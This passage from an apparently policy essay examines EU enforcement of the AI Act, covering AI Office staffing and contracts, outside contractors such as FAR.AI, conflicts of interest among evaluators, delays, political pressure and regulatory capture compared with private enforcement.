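Stan reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher number. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes her telling a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

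The EU's AI Office hopes to hire about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers them one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total, and only if the budget allows. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes many of the people who have tested frontier models, since several leading developers and evaluators are American or British.

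Outside contractors fill some of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth €9 million in total, for technical help with the most serious risks (MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025)). That budget is about one per cent of the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in embedded evaluation over five years.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it and its partners will spend three years working out how someone might misuse a model, building tests, and assessing frontier models for the AI Office. The Commission is relying on contractors for part of the technical work, but it still decides whether to punish a developer.

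SecureBio, one of FAR.AI's partners, also works with Anthropic. When the Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer during at least the previous 12 months, but it does not have to reject an expert who has had one. Banning such experts would make the evaluations more independent, but the Commission might struggle to find enough people who understand biological risks from AI.

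The European Commission can also call on a panel of 60 experts, listed with their declarations of interest on its *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel includes Miles Brundage, who helped write the January plan for private auditing, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. Public enforcement and private auditing thus draw on some of the same people, but the Commission, rather than the developer, chooses the experts for an official evaluation.

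### Slowness, politics and capture

OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and almost five months later the Commission had still not opened a formal case. The Commission may also learn of problems after others do. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

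Part of the delay comes from giving the accused company a fair hearing, and English courts show what can go wrong without one. The Commission can also act faster in an emergency, when it doesn't have to finish an investigation first. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and two others for complaints, which could help it learn of problems sooner. But the channels will help only if it has enough staff to follow up on what they receive.

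Political pressure is harder to answer. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where both companies under scrutiny are based, and it could drop a weak case in exchange for something it wants more. The AI Office is also responsible for both encouraging AI development in Europe and policing it. The Court of Justice can overturn an unjustified fine, but this does little when officials quietly decide not to fine a company.

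Private enforcement has an advantage here because a whistleblower under the False Claims Act can continue a case when the government prefers not to. However, the Justice Department can still ask the court to dismiss it. If Congress removed that power, a government could no longer protect a favoured company by having the case dismissed, but it would also lose a safeguard against bad suits.

Critics of public enforcement also worry about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Officials depend on developers for information, and an AI specialist on a one-year contract in Brussels may hope to work for a developer afterwards. Longer contracts and a waiting period before joining a developer would reduce this risk but might put off some applicants.

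Private evaluators face the same temptation, often with less protection. A developer can replace an evaluator it hired, but it cannot dismiss a Commission official or cut the AI Office's budget. It can only lobby the governments and members of the European Parliament who decide that budget, which takes longer and gives more people a chance to object.
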